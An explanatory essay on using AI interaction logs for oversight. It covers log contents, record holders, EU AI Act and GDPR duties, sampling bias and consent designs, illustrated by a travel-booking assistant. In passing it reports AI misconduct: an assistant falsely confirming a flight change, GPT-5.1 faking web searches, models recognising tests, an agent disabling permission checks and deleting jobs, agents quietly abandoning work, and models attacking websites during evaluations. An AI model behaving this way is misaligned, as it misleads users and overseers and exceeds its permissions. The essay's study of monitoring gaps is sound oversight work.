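# Using everyday AI system and conversation logs for oversight, with the privacy and selection-bias problems

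## What AI logs contain and what overseers want from them

A log is a record that a computer system makes automatically as it runs. Chatbots and AI agents (systems that act through other software as well as answering questions) log what users typed, what the model replied, which tools it called, what went wrong and how long each step took. Engineers need logs to find faults and bill customers, and developers, regulators and researchers now also use them for oversight. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation rely mainly on logs, and OpenAI has begun to use them in pre-release audits too.

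### One exchange and the records it leaves

Suppose a woman named Dana asks the chat assistant on a travel agency's website to move her Lisbon flight to Wednesday because her mother has surgery on Thursday. The agency built the assistant on an AI developer's model and runs it on a cloud company's servers. The assistant looks up her booking, sends a change request to the airline, gets a timeout error, tries again, gets a second error, and tells Dana that her flight is now on Wednesday. She learns from the airline's app that the flight wasn't changed, presses the thumbs-down button and phones the agency.

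| Record | What it contains here | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Dana's request, the reply, the agency's hidden instructions to the model | The agency, if it keeps a log; the cloud host or the developer, for a limited time |
| Tool calls | The booking lookup, two change requests, two timeout errors | The agency; the airline has its own copy of the requests |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote to itself before it answered | Whoever runs the model; the agency often gets only a summary |
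| Safety-filter scores | Ratings from classifiers that look for fraud, self-harm and so on, all low here | Whoever runs the filter |
| Timing and routing | When each request began and ended, on which model and server | The cloud host |
| Account data | Dana's name and booking number; the agency's own billing account | The agency has the former, the host or developer the latter |
| Rating | The thumbs-down | The agency |

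The interaction log consists of the transcript and the tool calls. In the example, nobody holds all the records, and they aren't linked automatically. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, explains how engineers deal with this. Besides logs of single events, they keep traces, which follow one request through every step, and metrics, which are totals and averages. Without a trace, the agency has two timeouts in one file and a confident reply in another, with nothing to link them.

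The reasoning text is the record most likely to show whether the model overlooked the errors or noticed them and misled Dana, but it is also the hardest for the agency to get. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives business customers at most a summary of the model's reasoning, along with an encrypted copy of the full text that the customer's software sends back unchanged in later turns. The agency may therefore be storing reasoning it cannot read.

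Analysts can learn a good deal from timing and account records without reading any conversations. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) uses a public log of these records from Chutes, a platform that serves AI models. The log covers 6.12 billion requests over a year and lists an anonymised account, the model, the server, and start and finish times in microseconds for each request. In the three one-hour windows studied, the ten largest accounts sent 77 to 87 per cent of the traffic.

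### Who holds the records

Who else can read Dana's words depends on which supplier the agency chooses. If it buys directly from the developer, the developer keeps a copy. When other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Some features also store threads and files until the customer deletes them. Outside services apply their own retention rules to whatever an agent sends them, so neither OpenAI nor the agency controls the airline's copy.

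If the agency rents the model through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts many developers' models, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the model's developer no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores flagged traffic for nearly all OpenAI models and all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. The agency may have no log of its own, because AWS leaves Bedrock logging off until the customer turns it on.

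Users have the least access to log data. ChatGPT users can export an archive, but when a writer at Asimov's Addendum did so, it contained conversations, uploaded images and thumbs ratings, and none of the metrics that OpenAI computes from them. Asking a chatbot about its logs does not replace having them. When the writer asked ChatGPT for usage statistics before exporting the archive, it gave a figure of 24 active days, but the exported file showed 29.

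In 2026, Anthropic and some of its business customers disagreed over who should hold the content of logs. Many businesses had zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or replies after answering. In June, Anthropic began keeping both for 30 days for Claude Fable 5. It argued in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a filter that scores each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms said they could not use the model on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use.

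Both companies then moved towards letting the customer hold the content while automated systems scan it. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert under the scheme in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's scheme sends flags to the customer's own staff. The change is partial so far, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's strongest models, with exceptions for eligible customers.

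On consumer apps, how long a record lasts depends on what happened in the chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but may keep a flagged one for two years and its safety scores for seven. It keeps feedback data for five years, and its privacy policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, allows it to store the entire conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Deletion therefore removes ordinary chats but leaves flagged and rated ones, so older logs can make usage look worse than it was.

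### Logs beside tests, surveys and incident reports

Tests before release put a model in situations chosen by an evaluator. Unlike logs, they can show a developer how the model responds to a dangerous request before any user has sent one. The weaknesses of such tests are the main argument for looking at production traffic, meaning real use of a released system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that test suites cover too few kinds of use, lean towards prompts chosen to cause failures, and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. To measure how easily a model recognises tests, the OpenAI team gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 per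 cent of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently when tested, which would make the test result a poor guide to what Dana will encounter.

Surveys reach people the logs miss, both those who never tried the assistant and those who gave up on it, and researchers can ask them why. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses counts firms that use AI from any supplier, which one developer cannot do from its own records. But survey respondents have to remember what they did and be willing to admit it.

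Incident reports capture harm that happens after a conversation ends. If Dana misses her mother's operation, the transcript won't show it. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and report it, and public attention affects which cases surface. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops run by NIST, the US standards agency, where one participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Reports also don't show how many conversations took place, so fifty complaints about false confirmations could come from a hundred conversations or a hundred million.

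Logs can supply that denominator, and they record what people did rather than what they recall doing. They take little extra effort to collect because the system writes most of them anyway. Reading them is harder. The NIST participants described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, logging as fragmented across distributed systems, and usage data as underused.

The strongest argument for logs is that they can reveal failures nobody had written a test for. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the company calls calculator hacking. OpenAI was not tracking this when it released the model. Williams and colleagues later took de-identified conversations from before the release, had GPT-5.1 write the next reply in each, and automatically searched the results for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They found that this search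 would have caught the habit before release. However, this was a single, fairly common failure, and the test was done in hindsight. Rare failures are much harder to find, and the team acknowledges that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

Asimov's Addendum makes the more political argument that a company's metrics reveal what it thinks is worth counting, and that its filter logs show which safeguards were triggered in practice, not which ones it promised. This holds only while nobody has a reason to count differently, and a firm that must publish its misuse figures has some incentive to detect less misuse.

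### The argument for linking use to harm

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) raise that last worry in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, but they still want governments to ask for such data. They distinguish information about which firms and sectors build on which models, held mostly by hosts; information about how people use an application, held by its provider; and information about incidents and wider effects, which outsiders often observe better. They claim that these are far more useful when combined.

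Stein and colleagues give the example of CV screening. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, while usage data might show that many employers rely on the same few systems. A regulator with both kinds of information can ask whether one model's bias is shutting the same people out across employers. Companies have little incentive to share the data and civil society groups cannot access it, so they conclude that governments should take the lead. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which tracks a drug's effects across the population alongside doctors' individual observations, and can then add a warning or withdraw the drug. They also cite transport accident investigation, which sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

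Stein and colleagues want the links to be causal, but most of the data they list could not show causation. Comparing usage and employment by region, for example, gives only a correlation. To show that a particular reply led to a particular injury, an investigator needs the transcript, a record of the injury and a way to match both to the same person. This is the most intrusive form the data can take. Stein and Dunlop had already warned in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom. They also mentioned arguments for monitoring only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

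Some of this has since become official policy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same three categories and notes that both the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and a NIST risk profile call for monitoring after release. Developers have started to publish findings from their own traffic; Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. There has been much less progress on the link to harm. Rao and colleagues found that incident databases use different criteria and that people are unsure where to report what. One participant asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" Backtracking may be even harder when customers store the transcripts, because an investigator would have to approach each customer separately.

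### People in the logs and people missing from them

Suppose the travel agency's assistant handles 20,000 conversations with 10,000 customers in a month, and in 40 of them it confirms a change that never went through. The *prevalence* of false confirmations is the share of conversations or users in which they occur. Here it is 0.2 per cent of conversations, but if all 40 involved the same frequent flyer, it is 0.01 per cent of customers. On a platform like Chutes, where ten accounts send most of the requests, a rate per request mainly reflects how those ten accounts use it.

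*Selection bias* is error that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from all cases. If the agency studies only the conversations that customers rated, it will mostly read complaints. A NIST participant expected this problem with pop-up surveys, saying that people ignore them or answer only when they are unhappy.

Data are *missing not at random* when their absence depends on the value that is missing. After her experience, Dana books by phone, and so do other customers whom the assistant let down. The next month's log therefore contains fewer failures, even though the assistant is no better. Collecting more of the same logs will not fix this, because the customers whose records would correct the failure count no longer appear in them.

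*De-identification* means removing names and account identifiers. The agency can delete Dana's name and booking number, but a colleague who knows about the operation and the trip to Lisbon would still recognise her.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. If the agency announces that exactly 112 customers mentioned surgery, someone who already knows about the other 111 learns that Dana did too. Adding a random number to the count before publishing it makes it harder to tell whether she was counted. The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. Including or leaving out one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 11 per cent when ε is 0.1. The limit applies to the published figure and doesn't restrict who can read the original transcript.

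Using logs for oversight always raises two problems, because logs reveal personal information and leave some people out. Dana told a travel agency's assistant about her mother's health to change a flight, so the log now includes her mother, who never used the assistant. This is an example of incidental surveillance, which means observing people through data that nobody collected for that purpose.

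Efforts to protect people can also change who is in the data. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request anonymised chat logs from users who consent, but note that the sample would be biased because users know their logs are being shared. Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million conversations, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all API traffic. Dana's conversation could not have been included because it reached the model through an agency's software.

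## Deciding what to record and finding the gaps

The travel agency does better to decide what to log by starting with the question its manager wants to answer. If it logged everything its assistant does, it would hold a great deal of medical and family detail and might still be unable to answer that question. Suppose the manager wants to know how often the assistant confirms a flight change that the airline never made. For Dana's case, the manager needs the sentence in which the assistant confirmed the change, the airline's response to each request, the state of the booking afterwards, and an identifier that ties these to one conversation. The agency has to look up the booking separately because a timeout doesn't prove that a change failed. The airline may have made the change even though its reply was lost.

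If the rate doubles in March, the manager will want to know why. The developer may have updated the model, or a colleague may have rewritten the system prompt, the hidden instructions the agency gives the model. She can't tell which explanation is right unless the log records the versions of both the model and the prompt.

### What each field costs

Some fields cost almost nothing to keep, and others are among the most sensitive data the agency has.

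| Field | What an investigator can learn from it | What it costs | A cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether the assistant replied before or after the error | Shows when a customer is awake, at work or away | The order of events, without clock times |
| Model version | Whether failures began with an update | Almost nothing | None needed |
| System prompt | Whether the agency's own instructions caused the failure | Long text, sometimes with business secrets in it | One stored copy of each version, and its number in the log |
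| Tool calls and results | Whether the assistant received an error | Booking numbers, addresses, sometimes passwords or access keys | Tool name and error code only |
| Transcript | What the customer asked and what the assistant replied | Private details such as Dana's mother's operation | Full text for a random sample of conversations |
| Reasoning text | Whether the model noticed the error | A second copy of the customer's details, and material that rivals want | A short retention period |
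| Outcome | Whether the flight changed | A link from the conversation to a named booking | A yes or no |

With the more limited versions, the manager could count false confirmations while storing very little of what customers wrote, but she would find only the failure she had already thought of. If a customer later complains that the assistant gave bad advice about visas, there may be no text to check. Keeping full transcripts for a random sample of conversations is a reasonable compromise, since it leaves most customers' words out of the log and still gives analysts something to search.

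Recording a model's reasoning text creates a security risk that is easy to overlook. A competitor can train its own model on the transcripts to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it uses at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and the copy also gets better at high-risk tasks such as coding or hacking. A software company with a few hundred programmers could log that many transcripts in a week.

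Agent logs need some fields that chatbot logs don't. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The standard requires the log of a security-critical action to record who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what decision.

A log can hold all these fields and still be useless if its entries aren't clearly defined. For example, if "complete" means only that the assistant finished its reply, then marking Dana's conversation "complete" in the agency's log is no evidence about the flight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a bare log may satisfy part of a legal duty to record and still fail to support a finding, because it doesn't define what the entries mean or how they relate to each other.

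### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also bases its logging rules on what the records are for. According to Recital 71, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), authorities and companies need records to trace a system, verify its compliance and monitor it in use. Article 12 therefore requires logging of events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, or let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The provider develops a system, or commissions it, and markets it under its own name, while the deployer uses it professionally. When an employer buys CV-screening software, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

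As the record-keeping guide from aai-institute notes, the Act doesn't specify which fields to log for most systems. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests including model versions, the origins of the training data and the deletion policy. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires logs of these systems to contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these fields to find out who verified a wrongful match, but not how often the system failed to recognise someone, because the minimum leaves out inputs that matched nobody. Leaving them out does protect the privacy of passers-by.

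These duties cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, and Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. An assistant that changes flight bookings falls under neither annex.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | For how long | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
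| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months | The same dates |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months | The same dates |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance and compliance | The system's lifetime | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect before December 2027 |

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Papers from before the change, such as *Right to History* (2026), give the earlier date of 2 August 2026.

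The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in force but has almost nothing to apply to yet. It is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone, so the general date of 2 August 2026 in *Article 113* applies to it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* shows that providers must use this monitoring to check compliance with Chapter III requirements, but those don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules that class a system as high-risk start on the same delayed dates. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027.

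The retention duties are limited. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* both cover only logs the company controls, and both let other laws, especially data-protection law, set a different period. Read literally, Article 12 requires a system to be capable of logging, and the other two require companies to keep whatever it has logged. None of them expressly requires a deployer to leave logging on, although without it the deployer would struggle to monitor the system as Article 26(5) requires. OpenAI and AWS also typically keep abuse-monitoring records for only 30 days, so an employer who relied on those records could not show an inspector the full six months.

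Older systems may never have to comply. If a system is on the market before the new dates, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, and one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model. An employer could still be using an unchanged CV screener in 2032 with no duty under the AI Act to keep its logs. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

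*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 21, which lets national authorities request a provider's existing logs. The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain data the Office needs for an assessment. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Traffic that leaves no record

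When customers have zero data retention, the provider keeps little more than a score or an alert for each exchange. Some of these customers are less protected as a result. Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or access key against the customer who owned it, and according to ai.rud.is, the company caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

Other business and API traffic may be logged, but often by the customer rather than the developer. Studies tend to leave out this traffic and temporary chats, as Williams and colleagues did. Most deleted chats are also missing from older logs.

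Published safety figures have similar limits. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives a total of 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. It describes the scanning as running on Anthropic's "first-party services", so the total is a poor guide to what people do with Claude through another company's cloud.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, but receives no record when somebody runs the model on their own machine. *Right to History* points out that Article 12 assumes a central provider, whereas a user running a model locally is provider, deployer and overseer at once. It proposes software that gives users a tamper-evident record of everything their agents do. An honest user could use the record to work out what went wrong, but somebody using an agent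 to write malware can choose not to install the software.

Providers' monitoring covers police use only partly, because Article 72 exempts law-enforcement agencies' sensitive operational data. This gap is unfortunate because a wrong output can do particular damage in police work.

Logs can also omit AI use by a developer's own staff. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but, as ai.rud.is notes, has no monitoring record to confirm this.

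Existing records may go unreviewed. Anthropic's automated monitors scan all the extended reasoning from common agent tools, but only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02 per cent of the remainder. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. If the monitor picks calls independently at that rate, it has about a 2 per cent chance of scanning at least one call in a ten-call incident.

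*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering essay on the site yage.ai, retells a case in which a problem was recorded where researchers could read it. Several agents were working on a safety experiment when one wrote in their shared notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques, and others followed. The researchers were watching automated scores, which stayed normal. Someone opened the notebook three days later, after noticing that progress was slow.

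### Eleven months without a flag

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a much larger failure. Outside vendors supply Anthropic with contractors who talk to its models and give feedback. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on any contractor traffic until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in that time, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model. The vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could keep out a would-be attacker.

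The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off the logging of flags as well as the blocking, so nothing reached the reviewers.

Anyone who had checked the flag count for this route would have found zero every week for eleven months, because logging was off. If a working filter catches nine attempts in ten, an empty log is fairly good evidence that nobody tried. With logging off, the log is empty whether or not anybody tried, so it provides no evidence.

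Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had typed on the platforms during those months and told it to flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clear case of worrying misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful ends.

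This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. A random sample of the transcripts it passed over would test that, but the 30 extra transcripts don't. Anthropic also argues that meaningful help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction, and that most of the conversations were short. That argument is hard to reconcile with the company's own reason for keeping data, which is that sophisticated users can spread misuse over many sessions and accounts.

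The investigation also depended on how long Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after six months, the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs of high-risk systems, the transcripts from the first five months would have been gone before anyone looked.

Anthropic had published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the setting was still wrong. In that report, the company did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it rated the danger as very low. It has since corrected that rating to low and wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The Next Web describes another issue on the same platforms, which Anthropic learned of from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The key gave access to Mythos Preview,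 one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks.

### Mapping the coverage

A company can look for gaps like these before they matter. The checklist below builds on the engineering advice in *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*.

1. List every route to the model, including contractors' platforms, staff tools, test environments and other companies' clouds.
2. For each route, write down who holds the records, which fields they contain, how long they last, which filters run and what share of the traffic anyone scans.
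3. Find every setting that can turn off a filter, and make sure that logging continues when it does. Log each change to the setting as well.
4. Send a test event through each route: a request that the filter ought to flag, with a label that lets analysts leave it out of their statistics. Send it from an ordinary account with that route's normal settings. Then look for it in the raw log, the flag log and the review queue.
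5. Repeat the test on a schedule and after every change of model or settings.
6. Compare counts from independent systems. If the billing system shows 20,000 conversations and the log holds 17,000, find the other 3,000.
7. Name one person who is responsible for each route. Transcripts that Anthropic had meant to keep out of its training data got in over several generations of models, partly because teams had conflicting ideas about who was responsible for the filtering.
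8. Report a zero together with the number of conversations scanned, and write "not scanned" where nobody looked.

One test message sent through the contractors' platform in May 2025 would probably have exposed the problem the same day. Test events can show that a flag gets from the filter to a reviewer, but an attacker who disguises a request may still get past the filter. They also can't be run on an open-weight model on somebody else's computer.

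Outsiders need to see this map too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents in which its models had attacked real websites. The newsletter writer thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company noticed them only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. In a letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asks which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether these were the only incidents. Without those answers, nobody outside the company can tell whether there were other incidents outside the runs it reviewed.

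Closing the gaps means watching more people. Anthropic's goal for its own AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to gather logs of all critical activity in one place and use AI to search them, including for worrying behaviour by employees. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. If the travel agency did the same with its customers, a reviewer could read everything Dana wrote about her mother, and the agency would need a lawful basis for allowing that.

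## Telling users and having a lawful basis

Dana mentioned her mother's operation to explain why she needed a different flight. If the agency's manager later reads the conversation to find out how often the assistant misleads customers, the manager is using Dana's words for a purpose Dana didn't have in mind. Dana wasn't asked about this use, though its aim may be good and she may even benefit from it.

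The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data. Dana's consent is one of six possible bases. The others include a contract with her, a legal obligation and the company's own legitimate interests. The duty to have a basis falls mainly on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For Dana's chat, that is the travel agency. The AI developer is normally a *processor*, which handles the text on the agency's instructions. For a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, the controller is OpenAI or Anthropic.

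### The GDPR's tests for reusing a log

The agency collected Dana's message to rebook her, and *purpose limitation* forbids reusing it for an incompatible purpose. To judge compatibility, the agency must consider how close the two purposes are, the setting in which Dana wrote, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect her and which safeguards apply. Counting false confirmations easily meets this test, because a customer who asks for a flight change wants it to happen. A study of how customers talk about sick relatives would be much harder to defend. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes with suitable safeguards, but it is less clear when a company's in-house study counts as scientific research.

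A company can avoid much of this test by naming oversight as a purpose before it collects anything. ConductAtlas compared Anthropic's privacy policies of January and July 2026 and found that the later one adds research on "the societal impacts of AI" to the listed purposes. Purpose limitation therefore matters most for logs that a company collected before it announced the new use.

*Data minimisation* means using only the data that the purpose requires. This favours the less intrusive data described earlier, such as error codes and a random sample of transcripts. The rule also covers who sees the data, so limiting access to two trained reviewers is easier to defend than letting a whole customer-service team read every transcript.

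Companies that analyse logs without consent usually rely on *legitimate interests*. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* explains the test for scraping websites for training data, and the same test applies to logs. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The manager clearly has a legitimate interest in knowing whether her assistant misinforms customers. But reading transcripts may not be necessary if software can compare each confirmation with the airline's booking record and give her the same number.

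In the final step, the balancing test, she has to weigh her interest against how the analysis could affect Dana and what Dana could reasonably expect. If the agency relies on legitimate interests, Dana can object, and the agency must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This protects Dana less than consent would, because she can't object until she finds out about the analysis.

An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* cites legitimate interests and legal obligation for using chats to prevent and investigate fraud and crime. Another archived version cites legitimate interests for people who use Claude through a business customer and so have no contract with Anthropic.

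The GDPR's rules on *special categories* of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, are the hardest to meet when using chat logs. The GDPR bans the use of such data unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and EU or national law can permit some uses for research or for reasons of substantial public interest, but legitimate interests is not an exception. Dana's sentence about the operation is health data about her mother, so Dana's own consent isn't enough to allow its use.

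The agency also can't easily argue that it wasn't looking for health data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's top court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. A strict reading of that ruling puts the legality of much bulk analysis of chat logs in doubt, because people often mention illness, faith and sex to chatbots. Software can remove such passages before anyone analyses the rest, but it has to process them to find them.

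Finally, the controller has a *duty to inform*. When it collects data, it must tell people what the data are for, its lawful basis for using them, how long it keeps them and who receives them. If it later adds a purpose, it must tell people before it starts using the data for that purpose.

A company that removes names from data before sharing it still has this duty if it can identify the people itself, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and several people complained that it had never told them about Deloitte. The Court held that the duty arises when the data is collected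 and depends on whether the controller can identify the person, so the Board's duty to the people who commented did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.

The court applied the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the GDPR has the same definition of personal data and the same transparency obligations. The court also held that pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for every recipient, which matters for the anonymisation tests in the next section. A developer that removes usernames before sending chats to an outside reviewer must still tell users about such recipients beforehand. But the GDPR lets the developer name categories of recipients instead of individual firms, and a phrase like "service providers" gives users little idea that a person may read their chats.

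The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and separate laws cover areas such as children's data and medical records held by doctors and insurers. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion after a quiz app collected data about users' friends as well as the users themselves (Fortune, 2025). But a company that accurately describes its log analysis in its privacy policy faces less legal risk in most of the country than it would in the EU, even if few users read the policy.

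Some states go further with consumer health data laws, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions a separate health-data policy for users in those states. That policy applies to people who connect a health app to Claude, so it doesn't cover someone who only types in their symptoms.

### Opt-in, opt-out and no choice

Anthropic has handled consent in several ways, sometimes at the same time. Until autumn 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in, as Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Under the new policy, it may train on them unless the user opts out.

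Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which announced the change that August, presents it as giving users a choice. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. It is fair to call this a choice, because everyone sees a screen with the question, and also fair to call it an opt-out, because the policy treats anyone who hasn't refused as having agreed.

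The same announcement extended retention to five years for users who allow training, and kept the existing 30-day period for those who don't. It covered new and resumed chats on consumer accounts and excluded business, government and education customers. Anthropic gave safety as one reason, saying that more data would help its systems detect scams and abuse and make them less likely to flag harmless conversations. But a single setting covers both safety and product training, so users can't contribute their chats to scam detection without also allowing their use in training a commercial product.

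The July 2026 policy kept the opt-out. ConductAtlas has recorded a newer version, in effect since 10 September 2026, and the main change it describes is to the section for Korea. The five-year limit also still applies. On its help page, Anthropic says that it keeps these chats in de-identified form and never trains on incognito Claude chats. If a user switches training off, Anthropic excludes both old and new chats from future training, but this does not affect models that it has already trained or is training at the time. The page now gives the 30-day period only for chats that a user deletes.

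Anthropic describes the training setting as an opt-out in its main privacy policy, but in its separate policy for non-users it refers to chats "where the user has opted into" training.

ChatGPT also trains on users' chats by default. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people struggle to find the opt-out or use it effectively.

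Users have the least say over how their chats are used for safety work. Even if a Claude user has opted out of model training, Anthropic's policy lets it use a chat to improve its models if its systems flag the chat for safety review or the user reports it. The permitted aims include better detection of harmful content and AI safety research. The opt-out also covers only training and improving models, which the policy lists separately from societal-impact research and fraud investigation.

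| Design | Example | If the user does nothing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Training on Claude chats before autumn 2025 | The chats stay out | Few people may take part, and they may differ from everyone else |
| Required choice | Claude's pop-up in 2025 | The user can't continue after the deadline | People may click whatever gets rid of the pop-up |
| Opt-out | Training on ChatGPT chats | The chats go in | Many people never find the setting |
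| No choice | Claude chats flagged for safety review | The chats go in | A false alarm overrides the user's refusal |

The last drawback means that an opt-out protects some people less than others. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about a bombing is more likely to trigger a filter by mistake than someone planning a holiday.

### People who never had a choice

If Dana had typed the same message into a personal Claude account, Anthropic would be the controller. The GDPR normally requires a controller to inform people whose data it gets from somebody else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Anthropic could hardly notify Dana's mother, because she appears in its logs only as "my mother".

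In its policy for non-users, Anthropic acknowledges that it may process such data incidentally, and offers rights to access, correct and delete the data where local law grants them. To use these rights, Dana's mother would have to know that the chat existed, and Anthropic would have to identify her among all the mothers its users mention. The July 2026 policy makes users responsible for having the necessary permission for whatever they enter. Under that rule, Dana should have asked her mother first, though few people would think to do so before rebooking a flight.

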